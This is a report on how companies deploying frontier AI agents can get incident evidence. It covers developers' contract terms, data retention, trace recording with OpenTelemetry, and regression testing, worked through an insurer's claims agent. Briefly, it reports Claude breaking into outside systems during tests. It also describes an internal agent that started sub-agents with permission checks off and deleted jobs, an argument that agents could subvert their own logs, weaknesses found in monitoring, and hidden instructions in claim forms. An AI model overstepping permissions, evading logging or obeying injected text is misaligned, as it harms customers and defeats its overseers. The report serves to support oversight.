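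A developer can also require customers to do work as a condition of using its product. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers who use its agent features are responsible for what the agents do and must supervise them in proportion to the possible consequences. Customers who opt out of OpenAI's normal logging must themselves comply with "any moderation and reporting requirements under applicable law". This is the nearest that the standard terms come to passing on a reporting duty, but it would be a stretch to read it as making a customer responsible for a report that California requires only from the developer. Microsoft designed its code of conduct for AI customers partly to fit new regulation such as the EU AI Act, which explicitly ties customers' obligations to law, though only to AI regulation in general.

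Changes to data retention are the best-documented route. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. Its *Service Specific Terms* allowed this even for customers it had promised zero retention. Companies whose privacy rules forbade such storage had to use an older model or find another supplier. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the models. Anthropic had expected the policy to be "unpopular with customers", according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative*.

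Less than three months later, Anthropic announced an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems examine a rolling window of the data for signs of serious misuse and send any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate them. According to *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer's cloud provider bills for the storage.

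Anthropic did move some monitoring work to its customers, but many of them had asked to do the reviewing themselves because their rules restrict who may see legal, financial or medical information. Anthropic said it kept the data to detect misuse that spreads over many requests, and it did not cite a reporting law. The episode shows that retention policies can create work for customers, but it is poor evidence that reporting duties do.

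It also shows that customers can push back. More than 100 companies advised on the design, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. But Willing's headline overstates their success. Anthropic's *Covered Models* page still showed 30 days as the default in November 2026, though eligible organisations could have zero retention until the new system reached them. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* adds that the June policy still applies to subscribers without an enterprise plan.

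OpenAI's equivalent, Private Safety Processing, could lead to more requests for evidence. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), OpenAI would receive a narrow safety signal without the prompts or responses behind it. OpenAI would then know that something might be wrong at the insurer, but would probably have to ask the insurer for details.

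Developers can also withdraw access. Anthropic may suspend a customer if serving it would cause "a material increase in the cost of providing the Services". An expensive new legal duty might meet that test, but there is no known case of a suspension for this reason.

An incident notice creates work differently, because each customer that receives one has to start its own inquiry. RadarFirst lists a vendor notice among the ways an AI incident may first appear, but describes no actual case. OpenAI currently promises notice "without undue delay" only of personal data breaches, which are security breaches affecting customer data held by OpenAI or companies acting for it. The misdirected medical report would probably not qualify, because the insurer's agent sent it through the insurer's own mail server.

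The last route is price, for which there are only predictions. OpenAI can change its published prices with 14 days' notice and Anthropic with 30. Neither lists a charge for incident reporting, but OpenAI charges 10% more on newer models to keep data in a chosen region, so at least one developer is willing to charge separately for a compliance feature. A general price rise would be much harder to attribute to a reporting law than a separate charge.

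### What the standard terms promise

The table compares the two developers' standard terms. The OpenAI column relies partly on a May 2025 version of the company's services agreement. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, shows that the January 2026 version keeps the termination right, the exclusion of indirect losses and the liability cap.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of incidents to the customer | Personal data breaches, without undue delay | Data breaches, under a separate data processing addendum |
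| Notice the customer must give | Unauthorised access to its account or the service | A compromised account, or an attack that may harm the service |
| Changes to the model | Notice only if an update "materially reduces" functionality; the customer then has five business days to decide to leave | No notice period in the Commercial Terms |
| Changes to the terms | Not part of the clauses tracked by ConductAtlas | 30 days' notice, but immediate if a change in law prompts them |
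| Access to logs | Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise may see usage logs; no general right to OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs | No general right; the new safeguards let customers hold the monitoring data |
| Retention | Up to 30 days by default; approved customers can have none, but OpenAI can exclude particular models | At least 30 days for the most capable models; other models follow the customer's existing settings |
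| Help with investigations | Reasonable help with personal data breaches; a data-protection audit at most once a year, at the customer's expense | No general promise in the Commercial Terms |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct and indemnities | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, except for indemnities |

Neither company promises to tell customers that a model has started to behave dangerously, or to help them find out why. An insurer whose AI agent starts approving doubtful claims could ask for help, but it would be relying on the developer's goodwill. The data-breach clauses are more useful if the incident also exposed personal data, because OpenAI then owes "reasonable assistance".

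The liability terms favour the developers more than the matching caps suggest. Suppose the insurer pays $50,000 a year in fees and a model fault costs it $2 million. It could normally recover at most $50,000, and nothing for lost profits. The caps do not apply to indemnities, which are promises to cover the other side's losses when an outsider sues. OpenAI's customers indemnify it against claims related to their own applications and content, and Anthropic's customers indemnify it against claims related to data they supplied. So if the claimant whose medical report went astray sued the developer, the insurer might have to pay without any cap. The indemnity to Anthropic does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of contract or violation of law. In return, both developers indemnify customers against certain intellectual property claims, which are unlikely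 to matter in an incident like this one.

Confidentiality clauses can slow a report down. The insurer can give a regulator Anthropic's confidential explanation of a fault only if the law requires it, and must promptly tell Anthropic and cooperate with any effort to narrow the disclosure. This is hard to do within a 72-hour deadline, and especially within DORA's four-hour one. OpenAI's agreement also bars public statements about the business relationship without written permission, so an insurer might need OpenAI's consent before naming it in a public notice.

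The same clauses restrict the developer. Anthropic treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information and may disclose them when a law or an administrative order requires it. It is unclear whether the White House's October demand counts as either. A cautious developer might ask the customer for consent first, which would add to the work of the customer's lawyers.

Customers have even less protection when they use preview products. Anthropic limits its liability for them to $1,000 or a year's fees, whichever is lower, and OpenAI accepts none. An insurer should probably not use them on live claims.

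### Buying through Microsoft, Amazon or Google

A company that buys a model through a cloud host has to check the host's terms too. When Microsoft retires a model version, it automatically upgrades many deployments, region by region, on a published schedule. The upgrade can happen before the new version is separately available in the customer's region, so the customer may be unable to test it there first. Microsoft's 2025 documentation promised at least 60 days' notice before a generally available model retired and 30 days before an upgrade to a preview version. The notices went to people with certain account roles, from an unmonitored mailbox. An insurer should make sure that one of those people knows how to act on them.

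Hosts and developers can also retire the same model on different dates. In a question on Microsoft's support forum, Alex (2026) complained that Microsoft was due to retire the video model Sora 2 on 2 June, although OpenAI would support it until 24 September.

The developer may keep some rights over the host's customers. Microsoft's terms let xAI and Meta enforce certain conditions directly against companies that use their models through Microsoft. Microsoft also checks prompts and outputs for misuse, and only "managed" customers may apply to modify this monitoring.

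Amazon runs the Claude models offered on Bedrock, and Google runs those on Vertex AI. Anthropic accepts no responsibility for either platform and ordinarily cannot see what customers send or receive there. The exception is its most capable models, whose 30-day retention policy applies on every platform. After an incident on Bedrock, Anthropic would by default have a record for a month if the model was Claude Fable 5.2, but might have none if it was an older Claude model. The customer's agreement with Amazon or Google determines incident notice, access to logs and liability for the hosting service.

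### When an integrator stands in between

If the insurer buys its claims agent from an integrator, the developer's customer is usually the integrator, so the integrator gets the email Anthropic sends customers when it changes its terms. The new terms also bind the insurer under the clause that Law Insider reproduces. If Anthropic changed them in response to a new reporting law, the change would take effect at once, perhaps before the insurer knew about it.

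Notices also take longer to reach the developer. If the insurer and the integrator each have 24 hours to pass on news of an incident, the developer may not hear for two days. A developer worried about the 72-hour limits in New York and Illinois could give integrators 24 hours in total, and integrators could then give insurers 12. A moderate deadline for the developer could thus become a severe one for the insurer, though no published contract shows this happening yet.

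Misconduct by one of the integrator's customers could also interrupt the service for all of them, including the insurer. OpenAI holds an integrator responsible for everyone who uses its product. It can ask the integrator to suspend an offending user, and may suspend the integrator itself for violating the agreement. Ferreira, writing for Tom's Hardware, described a company of 60 employees that lost access to Claude over an alleged policy violation and could appeal only through a web form. A similar suspension during an investigation could leave the insurer without the system it needed to reproduce the fault.

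An insurer in this position needs the integrator to use its rights on the insurer's behalf. Their contract should require the integrator to name the model version, announce replacements, relay the developer's notices and ask the developer for records when the insurer needs them. The insurer should also ask which retention setting the integrator has chosen, because that determines whether the developer will have a copy of the evidence. Anthropic allows some products built on Claude to offer zero retention to their own business customers.

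### The cheapest-preventer argument

A common principle in law and economics is that the duty to prevent a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). A company that must pay for a harm has reason to take any precaution that costs less than the loss it expects. If the law or the contract makes a different company pay, the company that could prevent the harm most cheaply may never do so.

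In an invented example, a fault has a 1% chance each year of costing an insurer €1 million, so the expected loss is €10,000 a year. The insurer could prevent it for €2,000 and the developer for €50,000. If only one insurer is affected, the insurer should do it. But if the developer's fix would protect 1,000 insurers, the developer should do it, because the insurers would otherwise spend €2 million between them. Who should prevent the fault depends on how many customers share it as well as on the cost to each.

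This supports giving deployers the duty to control permissions and data. The insurer can add a mail filter rule that checks the recipient's address against the claim. The developer cannot know the right address, and training cannot make the model reliable if the customer record is wrong. It makes sense for OpenAI to hold customers responsible for the access they give an agent.

For faults in the model itself, by contrast, the developer is usually better placed to act than its customers. If an update makes a model too ready to agree with people, the developer can check for this once before release, and can delay the release or keep the old version available. Otherwise each customer would have to find the fault separately, and none of them could retrain the model. The liability caps suit these faults badly because they limit the developer's contractual incentive to fix what only it can fix,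 though its reputation and regulators give it other reasons to do so.

Developers could reply that a deployer can prevent almost any harm by giving the agent fewer permissions. For instance, the insurer could stop it from sending emails. But an agent that can't write to claimants is worth much less to the insurer, and that lost value is part of the cost of prevention. The reply is strong when a narrow restriction would be enough, such as allowing emails only to addresses already on the claim, but weak when the only safe restriction is to switch the agent off.

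Some harms need precautions from both the developer and the company deploying the model. When a fraudster hides instructions in an insurance claim form, the developer can train the model to resist them, which helps all its customers, and the insurer can limit what the agent can send in case the training fails. Making either company solely responsible would weaken the other's reason to act.

Preventing an incident and reporting it may be cheapest for different companies. SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026) proposes considering separately who can act, who can stop the agent, who can prove what happened and who pays. The insurer holds most of the facts about its own systems, so it is efficient for the developer to ask the insurer for specific facts after a serious incident, even though answering costs the insurer something. The contract can allocate that cost separately by making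 the developer pay for long investigations.

Requiring every customer to keep full traces for a year is harder to justify on this principle, because most of those traces will never matter. The developer's best argument is that nobody knows in advance which traces will matter, and a customer cannot recover a deleted one. As a compromise, customers could keep detailed traces for a short time, and longer if someone suspects an incident.

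### Clauses to negotiate

Developers have fixed terms in advance for government buyers. Anthropic's terms for US government buyers who purchase through a reseller keep its service-specific terms as they were when the order began. A 2024 government version of OpenAI's agreement did much the same with its policies. Anthropic's version still requires the buyer to answer reasonable requests for information, so an ordinary company is more likely to succeed in limiting that duty than in removing it.

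The objections in this table are predictions, based on the developers' legal duties and standard terms.

| Clause sought | Why it matters | Developer's likely objection | Fallback for a small buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice within 48 hours of a serious fault in a model version the customer uses | Standard notice covers data breaches, so a dangerous change in behaviour could go unannounced | Early findings are often wrong, and details could help attackers | Have the integrator relay every developer notice within 24 hours |
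| A fixed model version, with 60 days' notice before it changes | The customer can test the replacement first | Some safety fixes cannot wait, and old versions cost money to run | Choose a named version where possible and check the host's retirement schedule monthly |
| Preservation of relevant logs on request | The developer may delete its copy after 30 days | Conflicts with privacy promises and adds storage | Keep one's own traces and export them as soon as an incident is suspected |
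| A named contact and written answers within five business days | The customer's final report may need an explanation of the model's behaviour | Takes scarce staff and may reveal trade secrets | If personal data was exposed, rely on the promise of help with data breaches |
| Limits on evidence requests: a stated purpose, only relevant records, payment for long inquiries | Stops a reporting duty from becoming open-ended work | The developer may have only 72 hours and cannot negotiate each request | Prepare a standard incident file with personal details removed, and hold the developer to the word "reasonable" |
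| Permission to share the developer's information with regulators and the people harmed | Avoids a dispute while a deadline is running | Regulators may publish confidential or security-sensitive details | Write reports from one's own records and use the exception for disclosures that the law requires |
| A higher liability cap for model faults, and no indemnity for them | A year's fees may be a small part of the loss | A single fault could bring claims from thousands of customers | Buy insurance and restrict what the agent can do |
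| Advance notice of changes prompted by new laws | Anthropic can impose these immediately | The developer must comply as soon as the law applies | Read the update emails; Anthropic's customers may leave at any time by giving notice |

Buyers can also ask for evidence before they sign. In TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026), Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick recommends an independent assessment as part of choosing a supplier. OpenAI gives customers its latest security audit once a year on request. That audit covers OpenAI's security controls, so an insurer would learn little from it about how a model handles claims.

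A small buyer that can win only one concession should probably ask the integrator to promise to relay notices. The buyer can keep its own traces and limit its own agent's permissions, but it cannot find out on its own that other companies have found a fault in the same model.

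## Recording what the model did

A deployer cannot rely on its suppliers for evidence, so its own traces may be the most complete record of an incident. A single run is the easiest way to see what a trace should contain.

In the earlier example of the misdirected medical report, suppose the claimant is called Martin. The scaffolding sends the model its standing instructions and the text of the claim. The model requests a search for "Martin", and the database returns two people. The model then requests an email to one of them with the other's medical report attached, and the mail server sends it. The next morning, the recipient phones the insurer.

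### What each company can see

| Evidence | Insurer | Integrator | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and customer records | The originals | Whatever passes through its product | Only the text sent to the model |
| Standing instructions | Often just its own additions | Full text | Full text, if it keeps inputs |
| Model version | The name that comes back with the response | The same name | The exact version and its settings |
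| The model's reasoning | A summary, or nothing | A summary, or nothing | Full text, if it keeps outputs |
| Tool calls | Full details, if the product exports them | Full details | The requests, and any results sent back to the model |
| What the tools really did | Database and mail server logs | Whatever the tools returned | Nothing directly |
| Safety-filter results | Usually only a refusal or an error | Usually only a refusal or an error | Scores and flags, if it keeps them |
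| Similar mistakes elsewhere | Nothing | Its own customers | Patterns across many customers |
| The phone call | Everything | Nothing | Nothing |

The insurer knows most about what happened, but the developer is best placed to explain it. For example, the developer could check whether other companies' agents had begun to confuse people with the same surname, but it would not know that a stranger had opened Martin's medical report.

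The full reasoning is especially hard for customers to get. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic has by default shown customers a summary since Claude Opus 4, to stop competitors from training models on the original. With Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also began using a smaller model to paraphrase passages of 50 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) in the text that Fable 5 produces between tool calls. An insurer that saved everything it received from Fable 5 would still lack some of the model's exact words. Later versions may work differently, so the insurer would need to check the documentation for the one it uses.

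Outside testers can sometimes see a model's reasoning. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, had access to Claude Mythos 5.1 "with visible reasoning" for 10 business days before the model's release (METR, 2026). An insurer investigating a single incident, such as a bad email, is unlikely to get the same access.

For now, the insurer has to trust the model's name, which is weaker evidence than it looks. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) notes that users cannot check which model produced a response. A routing service could secretly substitute a cheaper model, or an attacker could alter the text before it reaches the customer. Anthropic has built a prototype, FlashProve, that lets a provider prove cryptographically which model answered. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026)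 reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times the normal computing. At that rate, a claim that normally costs 10 cents in computing would cost roughly $7 to $9.50.

### A minimum trace

The insurer needs to record eleven things to reconstruct the Martin run. The last column shows how OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, represents each one. OpenTelemetry divides a trace into spans, each covering one timed step, such as a call to the model or a database search.

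| Field | What to record | Question it answers | In OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Start and end of each step | In what order did things happen? | Every span has both |
| User | The employee or automatic process that started the run | Who set the task? | A general user identifier |
| Agent identity | The agent's own name and the version of its scaffolding | Which agent acted, and had anyone changed its code? | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` |
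| Permissions | Which records it could open and whom it could email at the time | Should it have been able to do this? | Needs a custom field |
| Model version | The name requested and the name returned | Did the model change before the incident? | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Instructions | The full text, or a reference to a saved copy | Did the instructions cause the mistake? | `gen_ai.system_instructions` (optional) |
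| Retrieved data | The claim, and both customer records as they then stood | Were the data wrong, or did they contain an attack? | A retrieval span and `gen_ai.data_source.id` |
| Tool call | The request to send an email, with address and attachment | What did the model ask for? | An `execute_tool` span |
| Result | The mail server's reply | Did the tool carry out the request? | Tool call details; `error.type` if it failed |
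| Human approval | Who approved the email, when, and what they saw | Could a person have stopped it? | Needs a custom field |
| Business effect | Whether the email arrived, and who opened it | Was this an incident or a near miss? | Needs a custom field |

A tool call's result can differ from its business effect. If the mail server accepts a message containing a confidential report and a filter then blocks it, the tool call succeeded but nobody received the report. If the trace ended at the mail server's reply, this near miss would look like a data breach.

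The agent should have its own account, because if it sends email from an employee's account, the mail log will list the employee as the sender. GovAI wants reporting laws to require more reliable attribution of actions to agents and to specify which data developers must preserve. A rule about developers' data would not give the insurer any of the fields it has to record itself.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* makes recording the instructions and the messages to and from the model "opt-in". A company that installs standard tracing and keeps the defaults will record which model ran and how many tokens it used, but not what anyone wrote. This default is sensible for privacy, but it would leave the insurer almost unable to explain the Martin email. Somebody has to turn on text recording, preferably before the first incident.

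In the same document's example, software requests "gpt-4" and receives a response from "gpt-4-0613". The first is a general name and the second a fixed version, so recording only the requested name would hide an update. OpenTelemetry also warns that the recorded provider name may differ from the actual provider when one company's software interface gives access to another company's model. The insurer should also save the response's identifier so that the developer can search for that exact response.

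The standard is still changing. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the AI conventions had moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release by 21 August. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes in five successive versions, including details of tool calls in version 1.38, retrieval in 1.40 and a count of reasoning tokens in 1.41. An earlier design recorded every message as a separate event, which made long conversations hard to search. The insurer can still use the standard, but it should record which version of the conventions each trace follows, or a search across a year of traces may miss renamed fields.

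### Recording everything or a sample

Sampling is more likely to record a common fault than a single incident. If the insurer keeps a random 1% of its traces, the chance that it has the Martin run is 1%. If the same fault affected 200 runs, the chance of having at least one of them is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. One trace might be enough to diagnose the fault, but the insurer would not know who the other 199 people were, and data-protection law may require the insurer to notify them.

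Choosing which runs to keep is also difficult. OpenTelemetry lists the fields that software should supply at the start of a span to help make this choice, including the operation, the provider and the requested model. None of them would show that an email was about to go to the wrong person. The software can instead wait until each run ends and keep the ones with errors, but that would miss the Martin run, which ended normally. A better rule is to keep every run in which the agent sent something, made a payment or changed a record, and a sample of the runs in which it only read data.

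A company can record everything a model does without reading all of it. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI partly by sampling. According to the blog ai.rud.is, one monitor examined 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, but only 0.2% of most other internal traffic that used tools. The blog adds that the cybersecurity incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of risk all occurred in the traffic sampled at 0.2%. At that rate, a fault that affected 200 runs would have a one in three chance of appearing in the sample.

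Because Anthropic had kept its transcripts, it could search them for incidents that it had missed at the time. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during tests. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed a set of transcripts that the search had missed and found a fourth case, from January. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious.

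### How long to keep traces, and how much to remove

The January case came to light about seven months later. A company that deleted traces after 90 days would have had none left from the incident, and even the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs of high-risk systems might have been too short. That case involved a developer's test transcripts, though, and an insurer would usually hear about a misdirected email much sooner. A slow fault is a closer comparison, because if the agent gradually became too willing to accept doubtful claims, the insurer might notice only in its annual accounts.

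Privacy law, however, is a reason to keep records for less time. The GDPR lets a company keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, so "it might be useful one day" is a poor reason to keep medical reports for a year. A thief could also steal any copy, and the insurer may have to search every copy when a claimant asks what data it holds. The insurer might reasonably keep the full text for three months and the other fields for a year or more, and suspend deletion for any run that someone has questioned. It would miss some slow faults this way, but could miss fewer by keeping a small, redacted sample of full traces for longer.

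Careless redaction can destroy the evidence. If the software replaces every name with the same word, the Martin trace will no longer show that two people were involved. Replacing each name with a consistent code, such as "customer 1" or "customer 2", keeps the mistake visible. The insurer can store the key that links codes to names separately and give only a few people access to it. The coded trace still counts as personal data while the key exists, but a leak of the trace alone would do less harm.

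Another option is to leave the medical report in the claims system and save only a reference to it. This works for documents that never change, but staff may correct a customer's address before anyone investigates, and the reference will then lead to the corrected version. The trace therefore has to include the address the agent used.

Zero-retention agreements worsen the conflict between privacy and evidence, because they protect claimants by having the developer delete records that could serve as evidence. If the developer sends the insurer only a summary of the model's reasoning and then deletes the original, the full reasoning is lost, and the insurer can't preserve it by logging more because it never received it. The developer also keeps no copy of the inputs and outputs, so the insurer has more reason to keep their full text for a while and less room for error when redacting it.

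Zero retention also removes a protection for the customer. One of Anthropic's arguments for 30-day storage is that criminals who steal a customer's account or access key may use it to attack that customer. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic says it has seen such attacks and caught several only by comparing many requests over time. An insurer that insists on zero retention should be ready to look for these attacks itself.

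### Protecting the record

In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) argues that companies should treat the systems that record agents as security-critical, because logs help only if the agent cannot subvert them. The insurer's agent should therefore be unable to edit or delete its own traces, and the scaffolding should send them immediately to a separate account with different administrators.

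Each record can also include a hash of the previous one, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next record. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the insurer should regularly save the latest one somewhere else. None of this helps if the software recorded the wrong thing.

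Ordinary settings can do as much damage as tampering. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from contractors who rated its models' answers. According to ai.rud.is, the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so reviewers had nothing to alert them. Anthropic later checked the transcripts it had retained and found no evidence of concerning misuse. The insurer should make sure that no single setting can turn off both its mail filter and the filter's log.

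### How much storage this takes

This estimate is based entirely on assumed figures. The agent handles 2,000 claims a day and calls the model 10 times per claim. The input to the first call is 6,000 tokens long, and each call adds 1,000 tokens of replies and tool results. A token takes about 4 bytes, and the remaining fields take 2 kilobytes (KB) for each of 20 steps.

Duplication makes the largest difference. The scaffolding sends the whole history back to the model at every call, so software that saves each input in full stores the original claim 10 times. Those 10 inputs come to 105,000 tokens, or 420 KB, and the replies add another 12 KB. Saving only the first input and everything added afterwards takes 16,000 tokens, or 64 KB. The other fields add 40 KB either way.

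| | New text saved once | Every input saved in full |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 104 KB | 472 KB |
| One day | 208 MB | 944 MB |
| One year | 76 GB | 345 GB |
| Monthly bill for storing a year of traces, at 2.5 cents per GB | $1.90 | $8.60 |

Scanned documents would add far more. At 5 MB per claim, they would take up 3.65 terabytes a year and cost about $91 a month to store, but the claims system already keeps them.

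If a developer's reporting duties led it to require by contract that the insurer keep traces for twelve months instead of three, the extra storage would cost the insurer between $1.40 and $6.50 a month. Any serious cost would have to come from something else, such as software that makes the traces searchable, protection for nine more months of medical data, or staff time to answer requests.

The result would be similar for larger companies. IBM's 2026 survey of technology executives found that companies expect to run an average of 1,661 agents by 2027. If each produced as much text as the insurer's, storing a year of traces would cost about $3,200 a month without duplication and $14,300 with it, which is noticeable but small for a company with that many agents.

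### What surveys say about control and visibility

*Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (IBM Institute for Business Value, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives in 33 geographies and 19 industries, which IBM conducted with Oxford Economics in the first quarter of 2026. Two-thirds of the executives said they were accountable for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. Seventy percent said teams deployed technology faster than the IT department could track, and 77% said AI adoption was outpacing their governance. Only 11% felt completely prepared for the number of agents they expected within a year.

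The results support the claim that many companies lack oversight of their own AI, but they show little about access to evidence. Almost any executive who buys software is accountable for something outside their full control. An executive could also answer yes because they can't fully control their own sales department, even if every supplier handed over perfect logs. IBM sells software for governing AI, so it benefits from alarming answers. IBM (2026) separately reported that 62% of the 130 respondents in the UK and Ireland said they lacked full control, but that group is too small to show a real difference from the global figure.

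Companies in the survey also reported an average of 54 incidents in the previous year, according to *AI control gap widens as enterprise deployment scales* (Davison, 2026). The survey defined an incident as an unintended or harmful event that involved an agent and that a person had to correct. About 17% of incidents, or roughly nine per company, took more than four hours to contain. Very few would count as serious incidents under the AI Act, since this definition includes harmless errors.

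A figure of 54 corrected decisions a year is suspiciously low. The forecast of 1,661 agents is 38% above the current number, which implies about 1,200 now. If each made only 100 decisions a day, the low end of IBM's description, companies would be correcting about one decision in 800,000. Companies may have had fewer agents for much of that year, but probably not few enough to explain the figure. More likely, they did not notice most errors or did not count them, since executives who cannot track which agents are running are unlikely to know how often those agents fail.

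### Gaps in the developers' own records

Developers have trouble seeing what their own agents do, too. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers. Old instructions caused it to start more agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many computing jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic had neither logged nor automatically monitored the employee's use of AI, and learned of the agents only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this without a record.

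METR had doubts about the wider monitoring system. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking the system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developer did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. Examples left out of the public version led them to think the monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

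The review also has limits. METR called it "relatively lightweight" and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has also been improving its system, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an expansion of automated monitoring to most other internal use of frontier agents.

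All of this concerns Anthropic's internal use, where it controls the computers, the scaffolding and the logs. Anthropic has less access to what happens inside an insurer. If a developer reports finding no similar mistakes at other companies, the insurer should ask which records the developer searched, over what period, and whether they included customers with zero retention.

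## Testing whether the model has changed

Traces show what the insurer's agent did in the Martin run, but not whether it would have done the same a month earlier. To find out, the insurer has to rerun the same tasks on the agent and compare the results. Even a clear difference does not identify the cause, because a new model version, a faulty server or a change to the database search can each produce the same drop in correctly handled claims.

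### Seven causes that look alike

| Cause | Example at the insurer | Who can usually see it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer points a general name at a newer release | Anyone who records the name that comes back |
| Serving fault | The same model runs on a misconfigured server | Developer or host |
| Altered safety filter | A filter starts refusing claims that describe violent injuries | Developer or host; the insurer sees only more refusals |
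| Edited instructions | The integrator adds a line asking for shorter replies | Integrator |
| New company data | A storm brings in hundreds of unusual roof claims | Insurer |
| Changed tool | The customer search starts matching surnames alone | Whoever maintains the tool |
| Ordinary randomness | Nothing has changed | Nobody, without repeated runs |

A serving fault does not change the model's name. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a host can change its hardware, its software or the numerical precision of the weights while uptime and speed stay normal.

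The randomness in a model's replies is partly deliberate. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. At temperature zero it should always pick the most likely one, but replies can still vary. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) attribute this to successive requests running on different hardware and to other customers' requests in the same batch, which slightly alter the arithmetic. When they repeatedly sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" over two weeks, the probabilities for its first token kept fluctuating around a stable average.

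### Isolating the cause

The insurer can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. It needs saved cases from before the decline, each with the full input to the model, the tool results and a verified outcome.

1. Run the current system twice on the same tasks without changing anything. The gap between the two runs shows how much difference chance can make.
2. Send the current model the exact text from the old traces, including the old instructions and tool results. If it does worse than it did then, by more than chance explains, the cause is on the supplier's side. If it does as well as before, look at the instructions, data and tools.
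3. On the supplier's side, compare the fixed version names that came back then and now. If the name has changed, run the old version again, provided the developer still offers it. If the name is the same, count refusals separately from wrong answers. More refusals suggest a filter, and more wrong answers suggest a serving fault.
4. On the company's own side, restore the old instructions and test. Then put the new ones back and do the same with the data, and then with each tool.

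In the Martin case, the model might handle last month's saved inputs as well as it did then, and the mistakes might disappear once the insurer restored last month's search tool. The insurer would then have no reason to ask the developer for an explanation.

If the model now makes a different tool call at the third step of a replayed trace, the saved results for the later steps no longer fit. The insurer can instead compare one step at a time, or connect the agent to a copy of the database as it stood on the earlier date.

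Changing one thing at a time can also miss faults caused by two changes together. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes an instruction that damaged coding quality in combination with other edits to the prompt. If undoing each change on its own doesn't fix the problem, the insurer should undo them all and then reintroduce them one by one.

Testing the same fixed version on a second host can help to confirm a serving fault. If it performs badly on one host and well on the other with the same settings, the fault is probably not in the weights. Status pages are worth checking too, although early notices may contain little. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), posted on 27 October, at first listed only the affected services, not the cause.

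### Building a regression test set

A regression test set is a fixed collection of tasks that a company runs repeatedly to detect changes in a model's behaviour. *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026) reports that technology leaders warn companies to retest when a model changes. But serving faults and filter changes can happen without notice, so the insurer also needs to test on a schedule.

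The test set should contain ordinary claims in roughly their usual proportions, so that the insurer can measure overall success. It should also contain rare, dangerous claims, such as those involving claimants with the same surname or forms with hidden instructions. The insurer should score the two groups separately, because a new failure on ten dangerous cases would barely change an average over a thousand claims. Each near miss can be added as another case. Most cases can use invented claimants, which avoids keeping real medical reports for years.

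Ordinary code should do the grading where possible, for example by checking whether the email went to the right address. A person or another model has to judge whether a letter explains a decision fairly. If a model does it, the insurer also has to keep using the same version of that model, or a change in the grader will look like a change in the agent.

Running each task only once can mislead, because an agent that gets a particular claim right nine times in ten will usually pass a single test of it. Repeating tasks reveals the occasional failures, but after a few repeats it is generally better to add new tasks. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) found that sampling five prompts ten times each detected small changes better than sampling one prompt 50 times.

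Old test results are worth keeping because they help show when a model changed. If the agent passed on Monday and failed on Thursday, the insurer can tell a regulator roughly when the problem began and ask the developer what it changed between those days.

### How many trials a comparison needs

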